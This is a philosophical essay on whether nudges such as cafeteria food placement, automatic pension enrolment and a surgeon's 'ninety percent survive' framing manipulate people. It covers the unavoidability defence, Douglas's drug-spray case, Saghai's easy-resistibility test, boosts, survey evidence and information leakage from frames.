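Defenders of nudging often answer that some food has to be at eye level in a cafeteria, so the director does nothing wrong by choosing which. Thaler and Sunstein (2003) gave this answer in *Libertarian Paternalism*, five years before *Nudge*. They imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people take. She could choose the order she thinks would make her customers best off, choose one at random, or maliciously choose the one that would make them as obese as possible. Thaler and Sunstein ask whether anyone would advocate the random order or the malicious one.

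Thaler and Sunstein say the same about pensions. An employer who does not enrol new staff automatically still has a default, under which no money goes into the plan, and no law of nature requires that default. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that automatic enrolment raised initial enrolment from 49% to 86%. Both rules affect what employees do, so Thaler and Sunstein conclude that neither is more objectionable as meddling than the other. A 2025 paper co-written by the philosopher Andrés Moles calls this kind of reasoning possibly the most important argument that choice architecture is permissible.

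As a reply to the charge of manipulation, the argument has five steps.

1. Some food must be at eye level, some outcome must come first in the surgeon's sentence, and something must happen to an employee who returns no form.
2. Any such arrangement will influence some people by a route other than their own assessment of the options.
3. People will therefore undergo this kind of influence whatever the arranger does.
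4. If people will undergo a kind of influence anyway, choosing its direction deliberately adds nothing objectionable.
5. So it is not manipulative to choose the arrangement deliberately.

Levy would reject the second step because he thinks well-designed nudges work through people's reasoning, but both sides in this dispute usually accept that step.

The first three steps support only the weak conclusion that having some arrangement is not wrong in itself. Nobody can blame a manager just because one dish is easier to see than another, or a surgeon or language model just because one fact comes before another. Sunstein (2015) reaches roughly this conclusion in *The Ethics of Nudging*, where he writes that even nature and the weather nudge, and that it is reasonable to object to particular nudges but not to nudging in general. But the weather isn't trying to get anyone to do anything, so a critic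 can make a general objection to deliberate steering that doesn't apply to the weather. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* likewise denies that the case against nudging is a "non-starter", as Thaler and Sunstein had called it, because policy-makers take on responsibilities when they intervene on purpose.

The strong conclusion, that no deliberate choice of arrangement is manipulative, depends on the fourth step. The cafeteria example itself casts doubt on that step, because the malicious director also had to put something at eye level. A defender could reply that the malicious director's offence is the harm she does, not manipulation. But then the benevolent director is innocent because she means well, and having to put the food somewhere does little to excuse her.

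*Libertarian Paternalism* makes the fourth step look easier than it is by using "paternalism" in two senses. Thaler and Sunstein define a policy as paternalistic if someone selects it in order to influence people's choices in a way that makes those people better off. By this definition, the director can avoid paternalism by drawing lots. But when they say that paternalism is often unavoidable, they mean paternalism "in the form of effects on individual choices". Even an arrangement drawn by lot has such effects, but critics such as Hausman and Welch object to the deliberate shaping of choices.

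### The crowded train

Noggle gives a counterexample to the fourth step in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. A rival for the job is in the same car, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, to make him late for his own interview. Somebody would have bumped the rival anyway, but this plainly does not excuse Jones. Noggle concludes that the non-rational influences we all undergo by accident do not by themselves make it legitimate to use such influences on purpose.

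This refutes the fourth step as a general principle, but it does not yet show that the cafeteria manager does anything wrong. Jones wants to harm his rival, who cannot get back on the train, whereas the manager wants to help her customers, who can still take the cake.

We can remove these differences by changing the story. Suppose Jones has no rival and uses the crowd on the platform to ease a stranger away from the escalator and toward the stairs, because he thinks she could use the exercise. She can step back. This is far less serious than the original shove, but she could still ask what business it was of his, and "someone was going to bump into you anyway" would be a poor answer.

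Another difference favours the manager. Jones could have stood still and let the jostling happen by itself. The manager has no such option, because somebody has to decide where each dish goes. She is more like a platform attendant who must send the crowd through one of two exits. If one leads to the stairs and the other to the escalator, the attendant may surely consider which is better for the passengers.

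Viki Pedersen's *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* defends nudging along these lines. Critics complain that an architect who steers people substitutes her judgment for theirs. Pedersen replies that architects contribute to people's choices whatever they do, so they may consider what they are contributing to. Whether to contribute to a particular kind of behaviour is often within their own "legitimate sphere of control". This seems right about a manager who would rather not help sell cake, since she is partly deciding about her own conduct. It is less convincing about the surgeon, who must also say something but is speaking to inform a decision that belongs to the patient.

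### Replacing one influence with another

In *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas (2022) tests the argument by applying it to a drug. He reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that every influence a nudge exerts on people's choices is of a kind that would have been present without it. The second is that an intervention wrongs nobody if all its influences are of this kind. The nudge therefore wrongs nobody, because it merely substitutes one influence for another.

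Much depends on what counts as the same kind of influence. If Jack arranges the shelves on Tuesday instead of Jill doing it on Wednesday, the influence has a different origin, but that difference shouldn't matter. Douglas therefore counts two influences as different in kind only if the new one is morally more problematic than the one it replaces.

Even by this generous standard, a typical nudge might introduce a new kind of influence. It often replaces an accidental influence with an intentional one, and it usually changes the direction too, since otherwise there would be little point in it. For example, a customer may autonomously prefer unhealthy food, and the old layout may have happened to put that food in front of him. The new layout works against his preference. Defenders could limit the argument to cases where someone would have steered people the same way anyway, but this would exclude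 almost every nudge. So they have to say that differences in intention and direction do not always matter morally.

Douglas then imagines a cafeteria that sprays a safe drug into the air. Inhaling it affects customers' brains and gives them a mild desire for flavours that vegetables tend to have. The spray is visible, and people generally know that some cafeterias use one, but most customers never consider that this cafeteria might, and the staff do not mention it. Many people would say that the spray wrongs those customers. Yet chemicals already influenced their choices. The hormone angiotensin II affects thirst, low blood sugar makes people very hungry and impatient, and early pregnancy can cause cravings. The staff have replaced one set of chemical influences with another, and if that kind of replacement excuses moving the fruit, it seems to excuse the spray too.

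One could reply that a drug would influence customers more strongly than a shelf arrangement, or would feel different. Douglas answers that we can imagine a spray as mild as we like. Nudges also change the strength of an influence. If the staff had arranged the food to save time restocking, bottled water might have ended up at eye level, and it would probably have attracted customers somewhat more or less strongly than a salad in the same place.

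A better reply is that the spray interferes with people's bodies, because it acts on the brain directly, while the fruit has to be seen first. Douglas accepts that the spray may violate a right to bodily integrity, which nudges do not violate. But he points out that philosophers usually derive this right from a deeper one, such as a right to personal autonomy, which opponents of nudging say nudges do violate. Defenders usually respond that a nudge is harmless if people know that such methods are in use, can easily avoid it, and are not having their irrationality exploited. The spray could meet similar conditions, and it would still seem wrong if the government announced that some cafeterias use it and customers could ask the staff and eat elsewhere.

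Douglas leaves the defender four options. She can accept the spray, admit that some typical nudges wrong people, find a morally relevant difference between the two, or simply insist that there is one. Finding a difference is the most promising, and "easy to avoid" may be a place to start. A customer who dislikes the fruit display can reach past it, whereas one who dislikes the spray has to leave the building to stop inhaling it. Douglas could answer that she can stay and ignore a mild craving, so this is hardly decisive. But any successful reply along these lines would have to explain what makes some influences acceptable and others not. That explanation would then be the real defense of the nudge, and it would matter much less that some influence was unavoidable. (Douglas makes a parallel argument about Levy's defense in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions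 Can Too* (2022).)

### The alternatives

In *Nudging for Liberals*, Moles (2015) raises another objection to the idea that a nudge is innocent because it introduces no new bias. He borrows a case from the philosopher Victor Tadros in which a child is drowning and only David can save him. David could pull the child out by hand, but this would wet his favourite shirt, so he hooks him out with a claw hammer through the eye. The child is better off than if he had drowned, but David has still acted very wrongly.

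Moles also describes a salesman who takes advantage of a customer's exhaustion, which he did not cause, to sell her something. Moles calls this cognitive opportunism and is unsure whether it is a form of manipulation. He counts the eye-level fruit and the pension default as cognitive opportunism too, since neither creates the tendency it exploits. He thinks both can be permissible if people can easily resist them and the goal is legitimate.

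David's conduct is so bad because he could have used his hands. We should therefore ask what else the manager, the employer and the surgeon could have done.

The manager could arrange the food at random. This would remove any intention to favour one dish, but customers would be just as likely to take what they saw first, which for some would be cake. Thaler and Sunstein dismiss random arrangement for this reason. They may be right about a cafeteria, but they would be wrong about an election. Parmer notes that the order of names on a ballot has a small but well-documented effect across a whole population. An official who put her favourite candidate first could not defend herself by saying that some name must come first. She should draw lots, or rotate the names from one district to the next. Her job gives her no right to favour any candidate, so voters are entitled to a random order. How far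 this applies to a cafeteria depends on whether its manager has a legitimate reason to favour fruit.

The cafeteria manager could also arrange the food for an unrelated purpose, such as saving time on restocking. Opponents of the argument distinguish environments that someone has modified to change behaviour from those that nobody designed with behaviour in mind. The manager can keep her cafeteria in the second group, although this becomes harder once she knows how the layout affects people's choices.

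The employer could do better by making employees tick a box to say whether they want to join. Thaler and Sunstein deny that this avoids the problem. They call it one more option among many, and cite research by James Choi and colleagues which found that it led to higher enrolment than an opt-in rule but lower enrolment than automatic enrolment. They add that many employees do not want to choose, so making them choose is itself partly paternalistic.

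This may be a good objection to the claim that active choice is free of paternalism, but it does little to show that active choice is manipulative. An employee who has to tick a box knows what the employer is asking, and she makes the decision herself instead of having it settled by inertia. The effect on enrolment may only reflect what people want once they get round to deciding, so it does not show that the form steers them toward saving. Active choice does take time, employees may choose badly, and the employer still needs a rule for people who never return the form. But that rule would then apply to far fewer people.

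The surgeon can give both frames by saying that out of every hundred patients, ninety survive and ten die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one figure must still come first. But a patient who has heard both does not have to work out the second for himself, and it would be surprising if the order mattered as much as leaving out the deaths. The argument from unavoidability therefore shows that the surgeon must have some influence of this kind, but not that she must have as much as she would by mentioning only survival.

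### Declining to choose

A choice architect who doesn't want to steer people might leave everything as it is. Thaler and Sunstein's best point is that this may leave other people worse off. If Madrian and Shea's figures applied to her firm, about 37 of every hundred new employees would join the retirement plan at the outset under automatic enrolment, but not if they had to sign up themselves. An employer who keeps the sign-up rule can foresee that these employees will start saving later or not at all, and that they may miss her matching contributions. Most employees eventually join plans with a match, so many of them would only start later.

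Thaler and Sunstein admit that automatic enrolment may also hurt some employees, namely those who are badly short of cash, although they guess that the gains are larger. Since either form may hurt someone, the employer cannot avoid responsibility by keeping the old one. If she knows that it costs her staff money and keeps it out of indifference, they can accuse her of neglect. But they could not reasonably accuse her of manipulation, since she isn't trying to get them to do anything. That accusation would be reasonable if she kept the old form because it saved her the matching contributions. She would then be exploiting their inertia, even though she had changed nothing.

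### What intention adds

Several critics think intention makes the crucial difference. Till Grüne-Yanoff, whom Douglas quotes, says nudge policies are manipulative partly because governments use them intending to affect people's choices. Douglas also quotes Blumenthal-Barby, who makes a comparison with slavery. A slave's situation is terrible partly because someone else governs him, not only because he cannot govern himself.

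Intention changes an influence, though it isn't enough to make it manipulative, since a person who offers good arguments also intends to affect people's choices. Accidental layouts push people in various directions, and nobody adjusts them to get a particular result. A manager who wants to sell more fruit will move the bowls again if customers walk past them, so the customers' choices come to depend on her purposes. This is a reason to ask for a justification even when each nudge is weak. A good manager may also do better than chance, because she can change a layout that turns out to harm people.

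The objection from intention is weaker where someone was already steering people. If the previous manager put the cake at eye level because it was profitable, she was influencing her customers' choices for her own purposes before the new manager put fruit there. The new manager substitutes a different purpose, and the customers have reason to care which manager is acting in their interest.

The pension case is harder to defend, because the employer could have given her staff a form with two boxes and let them decide. The need for some default explains why she has one, but not why she chose enrolment. To justify that choice, she has to say how enrolment benefits her employees, and they can still ask why she didn't leave the decision to them.

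## Do nudges that prompt reflection escape the charge?

The employer in the pension case could keep the old sign-up rule and send her staff an educative nudge, such as a letter explaining what her matching contributions are worth or a reminder a week before the enrolment deadline. If an employee reads the letter, works out what they would gain and signs up, it is hard to say which bias the employer has used. The objection's first premise therefore does not seem to apply to educative nudges.

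Sunstein (2016), in *People Prefer System 2 Nudges (Kind Of)*, calls nudges that prompt reflection System 2 nudges because they target or benefit from deliberation. System 1 nudges target or benefit from automatic processing. On his account, statistical information and factual disclosures are System 2 nudges, while default rules and graphic warnings are System 1 nudges. The placement of fruit, like a default rule, is a System 1 nudge. Sunstein sees why people might prefer System 2 nudges on philosophical grounds, since they seem to respect dignity more and to promote agency.

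This defense does not apply to the pension default itself. In an article on misconceptions about nudging, Sunstein adds that nudges are generally transparent, and that even those that don't educate people tend to make life simpler. A critic who thinks manipulation wrongs people even when it benefits them could accept that defaults make life simpler and still object to them.

The contrast with System 1 also leaves out a useful distinction. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging*, separate nudges that trigger heuristics from nudges that block them and nudges that inform. A sign saying that a river is dangerous to swim in is an informing nudge, and it changes behaviour predictably only because most people want to avoid drowning. A compulsory cooling-off period after a purchase gives the buyer no new information, but it blocks a hasty rule of thumb from determining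 the final decision. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff find little to object to in informing nudges, and note that most of the ethical debate is about nudges that trigger heuristics.

### Adding transparency

A person may reflect on a choice without realising that someone has influenced her reflection. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (Hansen and Jespersen, 2013) therefore classifies nudges by whether they engage automatic or reflective thinking and by whether they are transparent, which means roughly that the person can be expected to see what the nudger is trying to do and how. The running examples fit the four resulting types as follows.

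| | Transparent | Not transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic thinking | A pension default that the employer explains on the form | Fruit at eye level, with no hint of why it is there |
| Reflective thinking | A reminder or a plain nutrition label | The surgeon's "90% survive" |

Pelle Hansen himself places a case like the surgeon's among the non-transparent nudges. In Policy Options in 2013, he wrote that the classic example of non-transparent manipulation is a doctor who speaks of survivors when she wants her patient to accept a treatment and of deaths when she wants him to refuse it. The other placements are inferences that depend on details. For example, if the employer hid the default on page nine of the form, the default would move to the right-hand column.

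Hansen and Jespersen also question the word "choice" in the phrase "manipulation of choice". In a blog post, *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation*, Hansen uses the contrast between automatic and reflective processes to separate behaviour from choices. A diner who picks up an apple without thinking has not really chosen it, so the manager cannot have manipulated his choice. This is a fair point about language, but the diner could still complain that the manager had manipulated his behaviour.

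The table shows that prompting reflection does not by itself clear a nudge of the charge, since the surgeon's patient reflects and the surgeon is still the standard example of a manipulator. It also suggests that an automatic nudge may be less objectionable if it is open. But openness helps people only if they can act on what they see. Defenders of nudging start from the finding that people often fail to act on their considered preferences, then say that nobody need worry because anyone who dislikes a nudge can refuse it. In *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, Hansen and Jespersen reply that being free to refuse in principle does not show that real people, with the weaknesses that justified the nudge, can refuse in practice.

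### Influences that a person could easily resist

The bioethicist Yashar Saghai tries to meet this difficulty for automatic nudges in *Salvaging the concept of nudge* (2013). He argues that an influence can bypass deliberation and still leave a person in control if it keeps her options intact and is "substantially noncontrolling", which means that she could easily avoid doing what it encourages if she did not want to do it. He places influences on a scale from coercion, which always controls people, to rational persuasion, which never does. A true nudge is close to the persuasion end.

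Saghai replaces "automatic" with a broader notion of shallow cognitive processes. These are fast and cheap, and they produce a response without full deliberation, though some involve a little. He says that someone can easily resist an influence on such a process under three conditions:

1. She has the capacity to become aware of the pressure.
2. She has the capacity to inhibit the response that it triggers.
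3. Neither the influence nor her circumstances seriously undermine the relatively effortless use of these capacities.

Saghai argues that even an unannounced nudge can meet the first condition. He cites psychological research on monitoring processes that run below awareness and can alert a person when her behaviour does not match her aims. For example, a diner who came in for cake will probably notice if he picks up an apple instead.

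Cases differ mainly on the third condition. Saghai says people are less able to notice and resist an influence when they are under time pressure, stressed, tired, anxious, distracted or submitting to perceived authority. The same is true when they are deceived or when important information is hidden from them. If an influence leaves the options open but is hard to resist, he calls it a behavioural prod instead of a nudge. In one of his examples, an investigator gives people a false memory of having loved asparagus as children, and they then report liking it more. They can still choose not to eat it, but the investigator has misinformed them about their own taste.

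Saghai counts the cafeteria layout as a nudge. He does not discuss the surgeon, but his list suggests that she prods her patient, who is anxious, may be short of time, and is listening to an authority. This result is sensible and does not depend on whether the patient's thinking is automatic or reflective.

The pension default is harder to classify. Saghai distinguishes influences that counter what someone already wants, facilitate it, or shape a preference where there was none. The default facilitates saving for an employee who has long meant to join and keeps putting it off. It counters the wishes of an employee who would rather have the cash, but she will notice and opt out if she feels strongly. A new employee who has never thought about pensions has no aim for the default to conflict with, so nothing alerts her. Saghai accepts that his test does not apply to her, and he concludes that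 influences which shape preferences from nothing are not nudges. His argument covers people with settled views, who perhaps needed the least protection, but many of the people whom defaults affect may be like the new employee.

Saghai's wording causes another problem. Someone with a false memory of loving asparagus could easily refuse it if she did not want it, but she wants it because of the lie. Saghai has to exclude this case through his third condition, because his basic definition seems to include it. In a reply to critics, Saghai (2013) drops the clause about what she wants and says that an influence is substantially noncontrolling if the person can easily resist the attempt to influence her. This is better, but the test now depends on what "easily" means. In his blog post, Hansen agrees that people sometimes catch and override their automatic responses, but says that doing so all the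 time would take far too much effort and attention.

Barton and Grüne-Yanoff treat whether people can resist a nudge as a question for cognitive psychology, and point out that people also need some way of knowing about the nudge to use that ability. High enrolment under a pension default does not show whether employees can resist it, because those who stay may be unable to overcome their inertia or may be content with the plan.

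Saghai thinks some choices, such as certain decisions about reproduction or the end of life, shape a person's life so much that others should control them as little as possible. For these choices, even an easily resistible nudge may be impermissible. For many everyday choices, he thinks public health authorities may sometimes use influences stronger than nudges. On this view, the manager has more latitude to influence what people choose for lunch than the surgeon has to influence a patient's decision about an operation, even if both influences are equally easy to resist.

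Wilkinson welcomes Saghai's project in a short commentary, *Thinking harder about nudges* (2013). He complains that *Nudge* had plenty of ideas and enthusiasm but too little conceptual clarity, and calls Saghai a friendly critic who wants to supply that clarity and an ethical defense. He says he would describe Saghai's particular concern as a question of manipulation.

If Wilkinson is right about that, Saghai has answered only part of the question. If a person could have resisted, the influencer did not control her, but a clumsy trick that anyone could see through is still an attempt to manipulate. Wilkinson holds that manipulation depends on the influencer's aim as well as the method. Ease of resistance is some evidence about the aim, since an employer who makes it simple to leave the plan is probably content for people to leave. But it doesn't show that the employer's method appeals to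 anything an employee would regard as a reason.

### Teaching a skill

Another way to respect people's reasoning is to improve it. In *Nudge Versus Boost* (2016), the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig contrast nudges with boosts, which train a skill instead of steering a choice. A typical boost teaches people to turn percentages into counts of people. Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of those who have it but gives a false alarm to 9% of those who do not. A patient who tests positive has only about a one in eleven chance of being ill, though many people would guess that the patient is probably ill. Imagining 1,000 patients makes the answer easier to see. Ten have the disease and nine of them test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 healthy ones, so only nine of the 98 positive results come from a patient who is ill.

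Someone who has learned this can use it on any test, including one her doctor would rather she did not question. Boosts therefore answer Waldron's complaint that nudgers leave a bad rule of thumb in place and work around it.

Boosts also demand more of people. A patient may be too frightened the night before an operation to learn anything, and the disappointing retirement seminars suggest that teaching people does not always get them to act. Boosts suit people who have the time and the wish to decide well, while defaults are meant for people who will not get round to deciding. A teacher can also use a boost to steer people. A fund company could teach its customers a real skill for its own profit by explaining how compound interest makes savings grow but not how annual fees shrink them.

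### Which kind people prefer

On the whole, people prefer educative nudges, as one might expect if such nudges show more respect. *Decisional enhancement and autonomy* (Felsen, Castelo and Reiner, 2013) reports the most detailed experiment on this preference. The researchers paid 2,775 people in the United States and Canada 25 cents each to answer questions through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read one scenario, about eating, shopping, exercise, investing or productivity at work, and imagined choosing between two employers (or two credit card companies), only one of which ran a programme to improve people's decisions. They then rated on a nine-point scale how much the programme would affect their preference.

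Every scenario had two versions. In the cafeteria scenario, some respondents read that unhealthy foods were "not as conveniently located" as before, and others read that all foods had "their nutritional content clearly displayed". In all of the five scenarios except the one about productivity at work, people favoured the programme more when it worked on conscious thinking. In all five, respondents who saw a programme's influence as more conscious also expected their decisions under it to be more authentic.

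However, the main comparison left out everyone who saw the programme differently from how the researchers had described it. Half of those who read about a subconscious influence rated it as more conscious than subconscious. When these people were put back in, the p-value for the cafeteria, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were none, rose from 0.006 to 0.38, although Felsen and colleagues say the results were similar. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that people prefer labels to rearranged food, though the preference for conscious influence held up for shopping, exercise and investing.

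Part of the trouble may be that describing a hidden influence reveals it. A respondent has just read why the crisps are hard to reach, which a diner walking past them may not know.

Jung and Mellers (2016), in *American attitudes toward nudges*, found that respondents in two representative samples of Americans supported most nudges, but viewed System 1 nudges such as defaults less favourably than System 2 nudges such as reminders and educational opportunities. Both samples opposed making people organ donors by default. Respondents saw System 1 nudges as more threatening to autonomy, which fits the philosophical objection. But they also thought System 2 nudges were more effective at improving decisions, so some may have preferred them simply because they expected them to work better.

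Sunstein's 2016 survey bears on this second explanation. He also found that most people in a nationally representative American sample preferred System 2 nudges in important contexts. When he told respondents to assume that the System 1 nudge was significantly more effective, many of them switched to it. Republicans, Democrats and independents gave surprisingly similar answers. Those who switched evidently thought better results could outweigh any worry they had about dignity. This fits the view that manipulation is only a pro tanto wrong, but it is equally possible that they never thought the nudge manipulative.

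An educative form does not guarantee approval either. *Which Nudges Do People Like?* (Sunstein, 2015), an earlier survey, reports that majorities rejected twelve hypothetical nudges, seven of them defaults and five education campaigns or disclosure requirements. Majorities supported 22 others, which were closer to what democratic governments do. *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2018) reports online experiments in three countries in which most participants accepted such policies, but a substantial proportion opposed them outright and wanted the government simply to provide information.

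Sunstein (2015), in *Do People Like Nudges?*, says that evidence about people's views cannot resolve the ethical questions, though it will affect what officials are willing to do. This seems right. A majority that likes a default cannot waive a dissenting employee's complaint, and people can approve of an influence because they misunderstand how it works. Surveys can still show that a philosopher who claims to speak for ordinary people is wrong. If most employees would not feel insulted by automatic enrolment, a critic who calls it insulting has to explain what they have missed. Surveys matter more directly on an account like Cohen's, because they can measure what people expect, and a departure from those expectations helps make an influence manipulative.

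### Labels, warnings and frames

The contrast between steering and informing is less clear for educative nudges, because someone has to choose what information they include. A nutrition label that gives only calories makes a bag of nuts look worse than a diet drink, while one that gives only protein makes it look better. Both labels are accurate, and a shopper could think carefully about either, but whoever chose the figure has already influenced what she will think about.

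Graphic warnings are hard to classify. Sunstein groups them with defaults as System 1 nudges. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff say that a shocking picture on a cigarette packet informs smokers but also exploits shortcuts such as the availability heuristic, by which people judge how likely something is from how easily they can recall examples. A smoker who didn't know that smoking damages the throat learns something from the picture, while one who already knew may only be frightened.

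The same mixture appears in a campaign on Montana university campuses, which truthfully told students that 81% of them had four or fewer alcoholic drinks a week. The campaign corrects a common mistake about how much other students drink, and it also uses the wish to conform. Saghai seems unsure how to classify it. He says it qualifies as a nudge because the figure is accurate, but omits it when he lists the examples from Thaler and Sunstein that pass his test.

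A disclosure can also fail to prompt reflection. Saghai describes a television advertisement for a medicine in which a monotonous voice reads the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. The company discloses the facts but makes it hard for viewers to attend to them. Even a simple reminder can become objectionable if it is repeated too often. An employer who wrote to her staff every morning until they joined the pension plan would be nagging them, even if each letter was informative.

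People who reflect may still start from premises that someone else picked. The surgeon's patient could spend hours weighing a 90% chance of survival against months on a feeding tube and never consider the ten patients in every hundred who die. As with Janice and her trip to Brazil, thinking at length doesn't rule out that he was manipulated.

A defender might reply that the patient did not reflect well enough, since a careful thinker would have worked out the other figure. But this reply changes the test from which system the nudge engages to whether it would still affect someone who had the relevant facts and thought the matter through. The employer's letter would probably pass, because an employee who checks the sums will find that the matching contributions are worth the stated amount. The surgeon's wording passes only if her patient would still choose the operation after hearing both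 figures, which she could find out by telling him both.

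## Do frames and defaults tell people something?

A patient who hears that 90% survive learns the survival rate and also that his surgeon chose to put it that way. If surgeons tend to mention survival when they think well of an operation, her wording is evidence of what she thinks. Psychologists call it information leakage when a speaker's choice of frame or default reveals something about their beliefs or advice. If leakage explains why frames and defaults work, the first premise of the objection is wrong about the surgeon and the employer, since neither would be relying on a bias.

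Psychologists have usually treated framing effects as plain mistakes. When a surgeon tells a patient that "90% survive", her statement is logically equivalent to "10% die", so it seems that a reasonable patient should respond to both in the same way. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, find a gap in this argument. It would work if the patient learned only the bare fact. But he also knows that the surgeon said "90% survive", and this is not equivalent to her having said "10% die". Any fact can be stated in countless ways. A cup that is a quarter full, for example, is also three-quarters empty, and twice as full as a cup that is one-eighth full. The surgeon did not choose among the possible descriptions at random.

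Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, had already proposed a stricter standard. Two frames are information equivalent when a listener can't infer anything relevant to their choice from the speaker's use of one rather than the other. Responding differently to two frames shows that the listener is irrational only if the frames are equivalent in this sense.

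### What speakers reveal by their wording

For leakage to happen, speakers must choose their frames in some regular way, and listeners must be sensitive to the regularity. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson tested both in 2003, using a cup with liquid up to the halfway mark. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) summarises the results. Speakers were more likely to call the cup "half empty" if it had started out full, and listeners were more likely to infer from "half empty" that it had. McKenzie and Nelson found the same pattern with medical treatments. Speakers were more likely to give the mortality rate when it was above the reference point (the usual, expected or initial level).

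In their 2006 experiments, Sher and McKenzie replaced the imaginary cup with real objects. Participants rolled a die six times and described the outcome. Some had a die with five black sides and one white side, and others had the reverse. The experimenters had secretly weighted some of the dice so that the rarer colour came up often. When a die came up black three times and white three times, 83% of the people whose die was mostly white described the result in terms of black, compared with 36% of those whose die was mostly black. Three black rolls are a lot for a die with one black side, and people tend to mention whatever there is more of than they expected.

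To test listeners, the experimenters gave each participant a full glass of water and an empty one. "Just to get things started", they asked some participants to pour water from one to the other and place "a half-full cup" on a marked square. They asked others for "a half-empty cup", and this group more often supplied the glass that had been full. The result also held for cups a quarter or three-quarters full. Participants did not guess the experiment's purpose, so people can apparently respond to leaked information without looking for it.

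A speaker's choice of frame can also reveal an opinion. In another of the 2006 experiments, participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or hopeless, with the same rate of successful projects in both versions, and then described it to an imaginary supervisor. They were much more likely to give the success rate, rather than the failure rate, when the team was brilliant. Readers had responded accordingly in a 1989 experiment by Duchon, Dunegan and Barton, giving less money to a team when they read about its unsuccessful projects. Sher and McKenzie conclude that a positive frame conveys a kind of implicit recommendation.

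The surgeon's leaked opinion on whether to have the operation probably matters more to the patient than the leaked reference point. Suppose "90% survive" suggests to him that 90% is high for operations of this sort. That would help someone choosing between operations, but the patient has been offered only one, and he already knows his chance of surviving it.

### How far the surgeon's wording should move a patient

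A worked example with invented numbers shows how much a patient could reasonably infer. Suppose 200 surgeons perform an operation that 90% of patients survive. Half of the surgeons favour it for patients like this one and half do not, so before his surgeon speaks, the patient should be 50% confident that she favours it. Surgeons who favour the operation say "survival" 70% of the time, and the others say it 40% of the time. That makes 70 surgeons in one group and 40 in the other. If his surgeon says "survival", she is one of these 110, of whom 70 favour the operation, so his confidence should rise to about 64%. In the notation of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

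P(favours | "survival") = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 0.64

If she gives the death rate instead, only 30 of the 90 surgeons who do so favour the operation, so his confidence should fall to about 33%. Sher and McKenzie prove that whenever speakers are more likely to use a frame if something is true, a listener should be more confident of it after hearing that frame than after hearing the alternative. The size of the change depends on how much the two groups of speakers differ in how often they use the frame. If the surgeons who did not favour the operation said "survival" 65% of the time instead of 40%, hearing the word should raise the patient's confidence only to about 52%.

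Now suppose the hospital requires every surgeon to say "survival". All 200 do so, and 100 of them favour the operation, so the patient should stay at 50%. The wording is no longer evidence of his surgeon's opinion, though it may show what the hospital thinks, since somebody made the rule. A patient who has not heard about the rule will still move to 64%. He has reasoned correctly from what he knew about how surgeons talk, but his conclusion is too confident.

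This is a problem for anyone who wants to defend a nudging policy by appealing to leakage. When surgeons choose their own words, 110 patients become more confident that their surgeon favours the operation (64%) and 90 become less confident (33%), so the average stays at 50%. The wording helps patients tell enthusiastic surgeons from doubtful ones, but it doesn't make patients as a group more confident. A policy-maker who tells all surgeons to say "survival" usually wants more patients to agree to the operation. If patients know about the instruction, they will learn nothing about their own surgeons from the word. If they don't know, the instruction may work, but partly by misleading them.

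The experiments with dice and glasses show that frames carry information and that people respond in the right direction. They don't show whether real patients respond by the right amount, because that depends on how often surgeons who do and do not favour an operation say "survival". In the example, a patient who raises his estimate from 50% to 90% on hearing that one word is right to raise it, but he raises it too far.

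### Does the inference cause the framing effect?

People might draw sensible inferences from a frame and still change their minds for some other reason. Two theories describe such reasons, neither of which has anything to do with the quality of the product. On Irwin Levin's associative account, "lean" brings pleasant things to mind and "fat" unpleasant ones, so people rate beef higher when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". According to query theory, a frame affects the order in which people look for considerations, so someone who reads "lean" looks for good points first and finds more of them.

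Leong and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the inference. They asked students at the University of California, San Diego, to imagine recruiting a high-school basketball player whose performance was "quite unusual". Some read that he had made 40% of his shots and others that he had missed 60%. The ratings showed an ordinary framing effect. On a scale from 0 to 10, students who read "made" rated his value to the team at 4.93 on average, and those who read "missed" rated it at 3.42.

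Other students read the same descriptions but, instead of rating the player, estimated how well a typical player shoots. In the "made" group, 55% thought that a typical player does worse than this one, compared with 28% in the "missed" group. On average, the "made" group estimated that a typical player makes 42% of his shots, and the "missed" group estimated 49%.

The experimenters then gave each estimate to another student as background information. These students all saw both frames, reading that the player had made 40% of his shots and missed 60%. They still rated him 5.50 if their estimate came from someone who had read "made", and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed". The inference alone had therefore reproduced a framing effect in students who had not seen a one-sided frame. In standardised units, this effect was about half the size of the ordinary one (0.40 against 0.81),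 though the difference was not statistically significant.

The experiment shows that such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect, but not that they usually do. Some students estimated a typical player's performance because the experimenters asked them to, and those who only rated the player may never have thought about typical players. Part of the evidence is also fragile, because the gap between the average estimates only just reached significance and narrowly missed it when the researchers put back eight students they had excluded for repeating the player's own figure.

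A surgeon who follows the advice to give both figures, saying that ninety survive and ten die, may still not be perfectly neutral. Students who saw both frames rated the player higher overall than those who saw only one. Leong and colleagues suggest that the double description may be part of the reason, because earlier research found that it leads to fairly favourable judgments. The comparison is imperfect, though, because these students also had an estimate of typical performance.

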